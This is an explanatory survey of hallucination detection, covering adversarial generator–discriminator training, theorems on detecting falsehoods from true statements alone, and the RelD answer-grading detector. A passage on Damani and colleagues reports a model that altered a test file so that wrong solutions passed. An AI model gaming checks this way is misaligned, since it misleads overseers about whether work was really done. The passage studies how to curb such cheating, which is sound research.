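Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each update of the generator, which required the least computation. The two models have to improve at a similar pace. A generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator may produce nearly the same output whatever random numbers it receives. Early in training, by contrast, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude outputs with near certainty, so small improvements hardly change log(1 − D(G(z))) and the generator learns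 little. The researchers therefore suggest training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start.

### What the best discriminator measures

Let p_data(x) be the probability of x in the source of the reference material and p_g(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The best discriminator for a given generator follows in two lines. The first is the contribution of x to V, and the second sets its derivative with respect to D(x) to zero:

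p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x))

p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)) = 0, so D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The formula depends only on how often x appears in the reference material and how often the generator produces it, not on whether x is true. If half of the texts come from the reference material and half from the generator, D*(x) is the probability that x came from the reference material. The table applies the formula to five sentences with invented frequencies.

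| Sentence | True? | Reference text, per million sentences | Generator, per million sentences | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." | No | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." | Yes | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." | No | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| "Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001." | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2002." | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

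The misconception about the Great Wall gets the highest score because people repeat it more often than the generator does. If the generator wrote it 32 times per million sentences, its score would fall to 0.20, even though the sentence would be just as false. The discriminator can catch errors that appear much more often in the generator's output than in the reference text, such as the wrong opening date for the Eiffel Tower, which gets a low score. It cannot distinguish between the two sentences about Kalai's dissertation, since neither occurs in the reference text.

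A real discriminator is a neural network that generalises from similar sentences, so it would probably give both sentences about Kalai roughly equal scores above zero.

### When the generator matches the reference text

With the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the reference and generator distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the reference distribution exactly. D* is then 1/2 for every text, so the discriminator is useless as a filter because any threshold either passes every text or blocks every text. If 5 per cent of the sentences in the reference text are false, 5 per cent of the generator's sentences are also false, and they receive the same score as the true ones. This does not matter in ordinary adversarial training, where developers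 keep the generator and discard the discriminator. Hallucination Self-Play uses a similar contest, in which a generator and a detector train each other, to obtain a better detector.

A generator that exactly matched an error-free reference text would not hallucinate, but the proof that adversarial training can achieve this match assumes ideal conditions. Both models need unlimited capacity, and the discriminator must reach its optimum before each generator update. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that the proof applies when training can change the two functions directly, whereas real training can only change a network's parameters. The proof also uses the true frequencies of the source, while developers have only a finite sample. Like ordinary pretraining, adversarial training cannot supply facts missing from that sample.

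### Why words are harder than pixels

The generator learns from a gradient, which measures how a small change in its output would change the discriminator's score. In an image, the generator can make a pixel slightly brighter, which shifts the score slightly. It cannot change a word by a small amount. No word lies one per cent of the way from "1889" to "1899", so the generator cannot use the gradient to find which word to choose instead. A typical discriminator also scores only complete texts, although the generator has to choose one word at a time.

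Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got round both problems with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's score for the complete text as the reward. To estimate the value of a single word, the program keeps the text up to that word, has the generator complete it N times, and averages the discriminator's scores:

value of a word = (D(completion 1) + … + D(completion N)) / N

If three completions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the word has a value of 0.7. Training then changes the generator's parameters to raise the log-probability of each chosen word, weighted by that word's value. The gradient passes through the generator's continuous probabilities, not through the words. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) explains that SeqGAN keeps the 2014 objective and optimises it with this technique.

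Yu and colleagues first trained the generator to predict the next word, then continued with adversarial training. In one test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether people or machines had written 60 short poems. They took 54 per cent of SeqGAN's poems for human work, compared with 42 per cent for a generator trained only to predict the next word and 60 per cent for the real poems. SeqGAN also beat next-word training alone on imitations of Barack Obama's speeches, which the researchers scored with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. None of the tests checked facts, so an invented claim in a speech could score well if its phrasing was typical of Obama.

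The training was also easily disrupted. When the researchers updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

### Proposals aimed at factual errors

Raaijmakers, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Augmented Generative Adversarial Transformers*, tried to use adversarial training to improve factual accuracy by giving both models the relevant facts. Their generator and discriminator are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and each has an extra component that reads a separate "memory". For a question about parking, the memory might contain the name of a garage and its distance. In principle, the discriminator could then learn to check answers against the memory, since real answers agree with it and generated ones often do not.

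The main data were 3,031 dialogues between drivers and a car's voice assistant played by a human. The researchers divided the task among three separately trained networks. The first replaces the details in a question with labels such as "distance", the second turns the labelled question into an answer template such as "[place] is [distance] away", and the third fills in the template from the memory. The researchers trained on 80 per cent of the data and tested on the rest.

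The network that fills in templates reached a BLEU score of 52, which the researchers describe as high, but it often got the facts wrong. In one case the memory listed Peet's Coffee as 3 miles away and the network wrote "1 miles". Its answer still shared ten of twelve words with the correct one. The other mismatch was "nearest" for "closest", so counting matching words penalizes a harmless synonym as much as a wrong distance. BLEU is therefore a poor guide to whether this system hallucinates.

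For the network that writes templates, the researchers compared versions with and without the memory, and with and without an extra penalty for using the wrong labels:

| Memory | Extra penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11.2 |
| Yes | No | 9.9 |
| No | Yes | 9.3 |
| No | No | 10.3 |

The version with both did best, but its small lead over the version with neither could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The results of a manual check were more favourable, with the right labels in 77.7 per cent of templates. Even a perfect template determines only which kinds of fact the answer will contain, and the penalty checks only the labels, not the values that later replace them.

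The memory raised BLEU much more in a second set of 1,369 exchanges about restaurant bookings, from 8.8 to 61.1. Here the memory held the customer's age and gender, which the system used to choose a suitably formal or casual tone, so the gain was in style.

All of these versions included the discriminator, so the experiments cannot show what effect, if any, it had on errors. Raaijmakers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not achieve high factual accuracy and propose adding a penalty for wrong values.

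The preprint *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim for CADAGAN ("Channel-Aware Domain-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Network"). CADAGAN modifies Meta's Llama and adds a discriminator meant to adapt to fields such as medicine, law and finance. According to the abstract, it hallucinated less than "baseline models" in extensive experiments and can correct errors in real time. The abstract names no datasets or baselines and gives no figures, so readers cannot judge from it how large the improvement was or whether the discriminator caused it. A convincing test would compare the same Llama model with and without the discriminator and have people check the claims in the answers.

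### One language model in both roles

Adversarial training of text generators returned in 2026 with much larger models. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, have one language model play the full game against itself. As the generator, the model receives four real examples, such as maths problems with solutions, and writes a new one. As the discriminator, it receives an example and has to say whether it is "Real" (written by a human) or "Fake" (written by a language model). The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to these two words:

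D = P("Real") / (P("Real") + P("Fake"))

Training alternates between improving these verdicts and making the generated examples score higher. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, separately for three kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of test questions it answered correctly after training.

| Training | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Python programming (MBPP) |
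|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68.0 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary training on the real examples | 68.6 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| Discriminator updates only | 69.8 | 49.2 | 73.2 |
| Generator updates only | 70.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 |
| Full game, one model | 72.7 | 53.0 | 75.1 |
| Full game, two separate models | 72.7 | 51.7 | 76.3 |

The full game did better than ordinary training on all three tests. On the science questions, which come closest to testing factual knowledge, the one-model version led ordinary training by only 1.6 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.4 points on each figure. It led generator updates alone, which use the model's judgments without training them, by 0.4 points. So there is little evidence that training the discriminator helped with factual questions. The evidence is stronger for maths, where the same comparison showed a lead of 2.1 points.

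The discriminator's scores also show that it had learned to recognise text written by a language model, which is a different skill from recognising errors. Before training, real and generated examples both averaged about 0.99. After one round, real examples averaged above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2, although Wu and colleagues found most of the generated examples reasonable and saw no obvious pattern that distinguished them from real ones. Real examples that the discriminator had not seen in training scored about as high as those it had, so it had not simply memorised them.

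Wu and colleagues nevertheless used these scores to filter training data. Their model generated eight times as many maths examples as they needed, and they kept the highest-scoring eighth. They then trained a smaller model on these and the real examples. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 57.2 per cent with real examples alone and 59.7 per cent after they added four times as many synthetic ones. When the synthetic examples came from the original model without a filter, accuracy fell to 54.3 per cent.

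The researchers credit the discriminator with removing "hallucinatory" samples. However, this comparison changes both the generator and the filter, so the improved generator may account for some or all of the gain. A direct test would count the wrong solutions among the examples the filter kept and among those it rejected.

### Leaving correctness to a separate test

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do not ask the discriminator to judge correctness at all. A separate test does that, for example by running a program to see whether it works. The discriminator compares human answers with model answers that have already passed the test, and estimates how likely an answer is to be human. The generator's reward is the product of the two results:

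reward = (1 if the answer passes the test, otherwise 0) × D(answer)

An answer that fails the test receives no reward, however human it looks. If the reward were the sum of the test result and the discriminator score, a wrong answer with a discriminator score of 0.9 would still receive 0.9.

The researchers tried this on faulty Python programs, with 22,000 training examples and 500 test examples. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, and the model made small repairs like those of human programmers. A model trained with the correctness test alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. A model trained with the discriminator alone learned to make small repairs but did not become more accurate.

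The discriminator's failure when used alone is directly relevant to hallucination. The human repairs in the training data were correct, so a discriminator could in principle have learned to tell working programs from broken ones. Damani and colleagues point out that its score would then have served as the correctness test and raised accuracy. The size of a repair was evidently easier to learn. Wu and colleagues raised accuracy without a correctness test, but on different tasks and by a few points.

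A discriminator can learn to use even shallower differences. When the researchers trained one on complete short stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. With the summaries, the share of stories that a language model judge preferred to a human-written one rose from 2 to 22 per cent.

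The most striking result came from a test of reward hacking. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return its solution with an unchanged test file, but it could cheat by altering the file so that a wrong solution passed. With the correctness test alone, the model cheated in more than 96 per cent of its answers. Adding the discriminator reduced this to about 1 per cent and raised the share of problems the model really solved from 20 to 60 per cent. The examples to imitate in this test came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10 per cent of them also involved cheating.

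The formula for D* may explain why this worked. Suppose that 10 per cent of the reference answers cheat and 90 per cent of the model's answers do. The best discriminator that considers only whether an answer cheats gives a cheating answer 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.10, and an honest one 0.90. Cheating therefore gets a low score once it becomes common in the model's answers. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around the 30th training step and then fell to almost nothing. But if the reference answers cheated as often as the model's, both kinds of answer would score 0.5 and the discriminator would not discourage cheating.

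Damani and colleagues did not test their method on factual questions. Applying it to them would require a way to check whether answers are correct, such as comparing them with a reliable record. The discriminator might then still help against reward hacking, for example by giving low scores to evasive answers that pass the check only because they say very little.

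## What a detector can learn from true statements alone

An adversarial discriminator takes its negative examples from the generator, so it may learn to recognise machine-written text instead of false text. Developers could also avoid labelling falsehoods by training a detector only on statements known to be true, which encyclopedias supply in large numbers. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that in its mathematical model this approach usually cannot work, even with unlimited data and computing power. It also proves that detection becomes possible once the detector is also trained on false statements labelled as false.

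### The detection game

Let K be the set of all true statements and G the set of all statements that a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector is not given K, but it has a list of candidate sets, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, that includes K. Each candidate contains the statements that would be true in one possible world. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered.

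The game has an imagined opponent, called the adversary, and runs as follows:

1. The adversary picks K from the list, picks any set G, and chooses an order in which to show the members of K. Every member must appear sooner or later.
2. In each round, the detector sees one more member of K. It may ask a finite number of questions about whether the model can produce a given statement, and it always gets the right answer.
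3. The detector gives its verdict on whether G lies inside K. It never learns whether the verdict was right.

The detector succeeds if all its verdicts are right from some round onwards. It may be wrong for the first million rounds, and it need not identify when its errors have stopped. This standard is called detection "in the limit". A collection of candidates allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every K in the collection, every G and every order of examples.

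Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the task with numbers in place of statements. The candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and K is the set of even numbers. If G is the set of multiples of 4, the detector should conclude that the model does not hallucinate, although it leaves out 2, 6 and many other members of K. If G is the set of multiples of 3, the detector should report a hallucination, because 3 and 9 are not in K, even though 6 and 12 are. The task is hard because the detector never receives a statement marked false. If 3 has not appeared after a thousand rounds, it may lie outside K, or the adversary may be saving it for later.

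In this collection, the detector can solve the problem by remembering the smallest number it has seen. Once 2 has appeared, "the multiples of 2" is and remains the right guess, so the detector can compare G with that set. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly remark that no detector exists for this collection, but their theorems do not depend on that remark.

### When true statements are not enough

A different collection defeats every detector. It contains the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number, the set that lacks only that number. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, use it to separate two conditions on collections. Suppose that the model can produce every number, so that it hallucinates exactly when K lacks one. The adversary can then proceed like this:

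1. It shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, but holds back 1. The detector would see the same examples if K lacked 1, so it must eventually report a hallucination.
2. As soon as it does, say after the number 100, the adversary shows 1. It then holds back 101 and continues with 102, 103 and so on. These examples fit a K that lacks 101, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination again.
3. The adversary shows 101, holds back a later number, and repeats the process for ever.

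Every number eventually appears, so K contains them all and the model never hallucinated. Yet the detector reported a hallucination infinitely many times. If it instead stopped reporting hallucinations, the adversary could withhold one number permanently, and the detector would miss a real hallucination.

In 1980, the mathematician Dana Angluin identified the condition that separates the two collections. Every candidate set must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside that set fully contains. The number 2 alone is a tell-tale for the even numbers, because the only other candidate that contains it is the set of all numbers, which is larger. In the collection with at most one missing number, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because for any finite group of numbers, some candidate contains the whole group but lacks a different number.

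### Detection is as hard as identification

Angluin's condition comes from an older problem, identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The learner sees the same stream of true examples but has to name K. Angluin proved that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale. Karbasi and colleagues' main theorem is that a countable collection allows hallucination detection in the limit if and only if it allows identification in the limit.

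One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. In round t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess for K and checks the first t statements in a fixed list of all possible statements. If the model can produce one that is outside the guessed set, the detector reports a hallucination. Once the guess is right, the detector raises no more false alarms about a model that never hallucinates. If the model does hallucinate, the search eventually reaches one of its false statements, and the detector is right in every later round.

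The other half turns a detector into an identifier, which is more surprising, because a yes-or-no verdict seems to contain much less information than the full set K. The identifier discards every candidate that lacks an example it has seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were the output of a language model, and names the first one that passes. When K is the set of even numbers, the two tests eventually give these results:

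| Candidate | Contains all the examples? | Detector's verdict if G is this set |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers | Yes | Hallucinates |
| Multiples of 2 | Yes | Does not hallucinate |
| Multiples of 3 | No, lacks 2 | Hallucinates |
| Multiples of 4 | No, lacks 2 | Does not hallucinate |

The examples eliminate candidates that are missing something true, and the detector eliminates those that contain something false, so only K passes both tests. In round n the identifier considers only n candidates, so it never has to run infinitely many detectors at once.

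The theorem is mostly a negative result because few interesting collections satisfy Angluin's condition. Even the collection of regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, does not satisfy it. Unlike the bound on generation errors, this result does not depend on calibration or on how often a fact appears in the training text.

### What labelled falsehoods add

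In a second version of the game, the adversary must show every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection in the limit is then possible for every countable collection. The detector keeps a list of the statements labelled false and, in each round, reports a hallucination if and only if the model can produce one of them.

This procedure never flags a model that doesn't hallucinate, because such a model cannot produce anything on the list. If a model does hallucinate, one of its false statements eventually appears with its label, and the detector is right from then on. In the collection with at most one missing number, the stream would include "101, false" if 101 were missing. The adversary could previously withhold this information.

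The proof is so short because the detector does not have to generalise. It works like a blacklist and would catch a wrong birthday only if that exact claim had already been labelled "false". It also does not use the true examples or the list of candidates. The theorem therefore shows that labels supply information that true statements lack, but not that a few thousand labelled answers can teach a detector to recognise errors that were not labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

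They see the result as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. The result is only loosely related to that method because people's ratings can reflect style as well as truth, as in the Radboud University experiment.

### Other sources of information

Karbasi and colleagues also call explicit feedback from experts "fundamentally necessary", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem proves that a detector often needs more than true statements alone, but that extra information need not be labelled falsehoods.

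Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, add marks to the true examples, much as comments accompany computer code. In the collection of sets with at most one missing number, for instance, every example is coloured red if K is complete and blue if K lacks a number. A learner can identify K as soon as it sees red. If it sees blue, it can guess that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen, and it will eventually be right. Charikar and colleagues proved that suitable marks exist for every countable collection and need at most one more colour than the alphabet has letters.

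Their paper is about identification, but such marks also make detection possible, because a detector that has identified K can compare G with it as before. However, the marks depend on K, so whoever adds them must already know what is true and, in this example, whether anything is missing.

A learner may do worse with a mix of unlabelled true and false statements than with true statements alone. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied learners that see pairs containing one true and one false statement, without knowing which is which. Suppose that K is either the odd or the even numbers. A single true example shows which, but the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on fit both possibilities. They proved that, when the data contain no errors, any collection that can be identified from such pairs can also be identified from true statements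 alone, but the reverse does not hold.

Errors in the data can reverse this advantage. Suppose that K lacks exactly one number and that one of the supposedly true examples may be false. A stream that contains every number fits every candidate, because any of the numbers could be the error. A detector could not tell whether a model that produces everything except 5 hallucinates, since it does if the error is 7 but not if it is 5. With pairs, by contrast, every correct pair must include the missing number, so a learner can find it by looking for the number that keeps recurring, even if finitely many pairs are faulty. Karbasi and colleagues' game assumes error-free examples, which makes the detector's task easier than it would be in practice, because real training text contains errors.

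### The trade-off between hallucination and breadth

Producing true statements is easier than judging a model. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite sets, a generator that sees only true examples can eventually produce only new true statements. In the collection with at most one missing number, the generator can always name a number larger than any it has seen. It makes no more errors once it has seen a number larger than any missing one, and it never has to find out whether a number was missing.

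Avoiding hallucination can reduce a generator's breadth, meaning the range of true statements it can produce. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is useless. The paper proves that a broad class of generators, including those that write one token at a time, can have full breadth without hallucinating only if the collection is identifiable. Their later paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, extends this to all generators. Full breadth without hallucination is therefore possible for exactly the countable collections where hallucinations can be detected from true statements alone.

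A weaker requirement lets the generator leave out a finite number of true statements. The generator that names only larger numbers meets it, because at any point there are only finitely many smaller numbers. But its range changes as it sees more examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the range must eventually stop changing, even this weaker requirement is achievable only for identifiable collections. Labelled negative examples remove this restriction too, because they allow full breadth without hallucination for every countable collection.

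Later work measures breadth as the share of K that a generator covers, counted along a fixed ranking of the statements. A generator that eventually stops making errors can always cover half of K. It cannot guarantee more, because the adversary can show about half of the statements first, and those no longer count as new. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, show that this average can hide large gaps. They measured coverage in every long stretch of the ranking and found that for some collections the best guarantee is zero. If neighbouring statements concern similar subjects, a generator could cover half of K overall and still produce almost no statements about some topics.

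Allowing a few errors can help a generator produce more true statements on time. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives each true statement a deadline, with earlier deadlines for more important ones. For some collections, a generator that eventually stops hallucinating cannot guarantee any positive share of K on time, however generous the deadlines are. A generator whose error rate only has to approach zero can produce half of K on time if the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to a statement's rank. For example, if the statement ranked i is due by round i², the permitted error rate after t rounds must shrink more slowly than 1/√t.

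However, allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* constructs an uncountable collection for which a generator can eventually stop making errors but can cover only a negligible share of K, whatever error rate is allowed.

### How far the theorems apply to real detectors

The detection game leaves out prompts, so a statement is true or false regardless of any question. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompted models but leave the proof for later. They also say the results carry over to examples drawn at random, so the impossibility result does not depend on an adversary who presents them in the worst order.

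A greater difference from practice is that the detector judges a whole model, so one false statement among trillions counts as much as constant errors. An ordinary language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so G, taken literally, contains nearly everything, and the detector would almost always answer "hallucinates". Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could tell if the share of hallucinations exceeds a chosen threshold, which would be closer to what users need to know.

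For a single answer, the standard of success in the limit is too easy to meet. A detector can call the answer false until it appears among the true examples, and call it true from then on. This works for any K, because every true statement eventually appears. But this detector would be useless to a reader, because it would reject every true answer it had not yet seen. The impossibility theorem therefore does not rule out a useful detector of individual answers, which has to be right most of the time after a limited amount of training.

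Checking a claim against a supplied document is also a different task, because the document gives the detector information about K at the time of judgment. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compared detection with and without reference documents on questions about scientists, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. A checker that received the scientists' full profiles scored 0.809. Six detectors that relied on the model's internal signals or its uncertainty, without the profiles, scored between 0.528 and 0.657. On questions where the model demonstrably had both relevant facts, the checker scored 0.717 and the best of the other detectors scored 0.730. The profiles seem to have helped mainly when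 the model lacked the facts.

Labelled examples have not guaranteed success either. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined leading detectors that use a model's internal signals. Much of the detectors' success on RAGTruth, a standard set of labelled answers, came from a misleading correlation in the data. Once the researchers controlled for it, the leading method did no better than a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. All the methods they analysed performed close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of data. They recommend tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, and knew of no method based purely on internal signals that had been evaluated according to their guidelines.

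## RelD, a discriminator trained on graded answers

RelD is an early discriminator for the answers of large language models. Researchers from Fudan University, Microsoft and several other institutions presented it in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They collected answers from five language models, graded them with a formula and trained a smaller model to predict the grades (Chen, Wen and colleagues, *Hallucination Detection*, 2024). The five language models are now obsolete, but researchers still build detectors this way. The study also tests RelD on unfamiliar datasets, as Dubanowska and colleagues recommend.

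### Grading 1.4 million answers

The training data, called RelQA, come from nine existing collections of questions with reference answers, in English and Chinese. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and NewsQA has questions about news articles. QuAC and CoQA consist of conversations, and two collections are versions of the quiz dataset TriviaQA. Most questions come with a context, such as an article that contains the answer. LLaMA-7B, BLOOM-7B, GPT-J-6B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 each answered all 274,426 questions three times. The researchers kept each model's majority answer to each question, which gave 1,372,130 answers.

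People could not grade so many answers one by one, so Chen and colleagues combined several measures:

- **Model ratings.** A language model rated how good each answer was and how similar it was to the reference answer.
- **A "human score".** An answer counted as reliable if it was the same as the reference and had a goodness rating of 4 or 5. It counted as unreliable if it differed and had a rating of 1 to 3. All other answers were "ambiguous".
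- **Automatic text measures.** Most of these compare the wording or meaning of an answer with the reference. They include BLEU and ROUGE, a similar measure of shared words. Another, Distinct-N, measures how varied the answer's wording is.

A weighted average of these measures gives a final score between 0 and 1. Answers above 0.5 count as reliable, and 743,910 answers, or 54 per cent, passed.

### From ten grades to one score

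RelD receives a question, its context and an answer. It is based on ELECTRA, an encoder, which is a language model that represents a text as numbers for a classifier to use and does not write a continuation. Chen and colleagues first trained it to predict the final score directly, but this worked poorly. They then divided the scores into ten classes, from lowest to highest, and trained RelD to give a probability for each class. A formula turns the ten probabilities into one number:

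p′ = (Σ wᵢ·pᵢ − w_min) / (w_max − w_min)

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i, wᵢ is its weight, and w_min and w_max are the lowest and highest weights. The following example uses weights from 1 to 10 and three invented answers.

| Answer | Class probabilities | Weighted sum | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Class 6: 0.2, class 7: 0.5, class 8: 0.3 | 7.1 | 0.68 |
| B | Class 1: 0.3, class 2: 0.5, class 3: 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
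| C | Class 1: 0.5, class 10: 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.50 |

For answer A, the calculation is (7.1 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, A passes and B fails. The researchers also tried using only the highest class probability, but that is 0.5 for all three answers, so it cannot separate good answers from bad ones. In their tests, the weighted average agreed better with human ratings.

Chen and colleagues call p′ a probability, but it is an average grade on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.68 does not mean that the answer has a 68 per cent chance of being true. The average also hides some of RelD's uncertainty. Answer C gets 0.50 because RelD rates it as either excellent or terrible, but an answer that RelD places firmly in the middle classes would get the same score.

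The choice of encoder made little difference. Replacing ELECTRA with DeBERTa, a similar model, lowered the results by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### Accuracy and agreement with people

The researchers compared RelD's verdicts with those of their own formula and, separately, with human ratings. Nine volunteers in three groups rated 9,000 answers, 1,000 from each collection.

| Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy, compared with the formula | AUC, compared with people |
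|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.855 | 0.826 |
| BLOOM | 0.846 | 0.830 |
| GPT-J | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| GPT-3 | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.881 | 0.894 |

The AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.894 for GPT-3.5 means that RelD scores an answer that people accepted above one that they rejected about 89 times in 100. AUC does not depend on a threshold or on the share of hallucinations in the data (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026, *PARALLAX*). This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but users cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

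Two features of the study may have made the task easier than it would be in everyday use. When the volunteers disagreed too much about an answer, the researchers replaced it with another, so the test contains few disputed cases. The collections also differ greatly in difficulty. By the formula, 79 per cent of answers to SQuAD questions are reliable, compared with 16 per cent for QuAC. A classifier that only identified which collection a question came from, and always gave that collection's more common verdict, would be right about 64 per cent of the time, averaged over the nine collections.

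The misleading correlation that Dubanowska and colleagues found in RAGTruth is a shortcut of this kind. One of the dataset's three tasks is to write a text from structured data. Annotators found hallucinations in 86 per cent of one Llama model's answers to that task, and in about half of its answers to the other two tasks. A rule that flagged all the answers to the data task, and only those, had an AUC of 0.71, while ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal signals, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

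### Results on unseen datasets

To see how well RelD generalises, Chen and colleagues trained it on between one and eight of the collections and tested it on the rest. For each number of training collections, they repeated the test five times with different collections. The table shows averages for GPT-3.5's answers. "Familiar" means new answers from the collections used in training.

| Collections in training | AUC with people, familiar | AUC with people, unseen | Accuracy with the formula, familiar | Accuracy with the formula, unseen |
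|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.445 | 0.711 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| 8 | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.836 | 0.824 |

After training on one collection, RelD had an AUC of 0.445 on the others, which is worse than guessing. It ranked rejected answers above accepted ones slightly more often than the reverse. Training on eight collections raised the AUC on unseen collections to 0.795, still 8.5 points below the AUC on familiar ones. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap at that stage, and the other four models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points.

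Variety may not explain all of the improvement, because adding collections also added training examples. The researchers took 3,000 answers from each collection and held back 30 per cent for testing, so RelD had about 2,100 training examples with one collection and 16,800 with eight. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a similar classifier, which reached an F1 of only 0.01 with 2,100 examples but 0.70 with 5,300. RelD's AUC of only 0.586 on familiar data suggests that it also had too few examples.

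With eight collections, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on unseen data, but agreement with people fell by much more, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the decline. RelD had apparently learned to predict the formula's result on new kinds of questions better than what people would accept.

These tests all use question answering, and the two versions of TriviaQA are similar, so an "unseen" collection was not always very different from the training data. Chundru and Biswas tested their classifier on data that differed more. Its AUC was 0.977 on HaluEval, a general collection of correct and hallucinated answers, but only 0.515 on biomedical claims, nearly all of which it flagged as hallucinated. An encoder pretrained on medical papers reached 0.808 after training on 484 biomedical examples, though the test contained only 106 claims.

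### What the labels reward

RelD can only be as good as the grades it learned to predict, and several of the measures behind those grades reward answers for sharing words with the reference. A false answer can share most of its words with the reference, as the wrong distance to Peet's Coffee did. A true answer can also score low. If the reference is just "1889", the true answer "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" gets a word-overlap F1 of only 29 per cent, because five of its six words are not in the reference.

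*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgment on 200 answers, many of which the researchers had chosen because ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini, a language model, disagreed about them. People confirmed only 40 per cent of the hallucinations that ROUGE flagged, compared with 74 per cent of those that GPT-4o-mini flagged. Each method found 96 per cent of the real hallucinations.

A better threshold does not solve the problem. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tuned the ROUGE threshold on part of a set of 900 answers and tested it on the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 between two people, but only 0.35 to 0.47 between ROUGE and a person. With the lower thresholds that tuning produced, ROUGE raised fewer false alarms but missed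 many hallucinations.

Model ratings can be much better, depending on the instructions. When Valjakka and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to judge answers by their faithfulness to the short reference, it often rejected correct answers that contained extra true details. Its kappa on answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.31 to 0.78 when they told it to judge factual correctness and not to treat missing support as an error.

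RelD's formula should be more accurate than ROUGE alone because it combines many measures, with weights that Chen and colleagues adjusted to fit human ratings. However, they describe only one set of human ratings, so they may have tested the formula on the same ratings they used to set its weights. The formula also includes measures that have little to do with truth. For example, 98 per cent of QuAC answers scored in the top third of the scale for varied wording, but the formula counted only 16 per cent of them as reliable.

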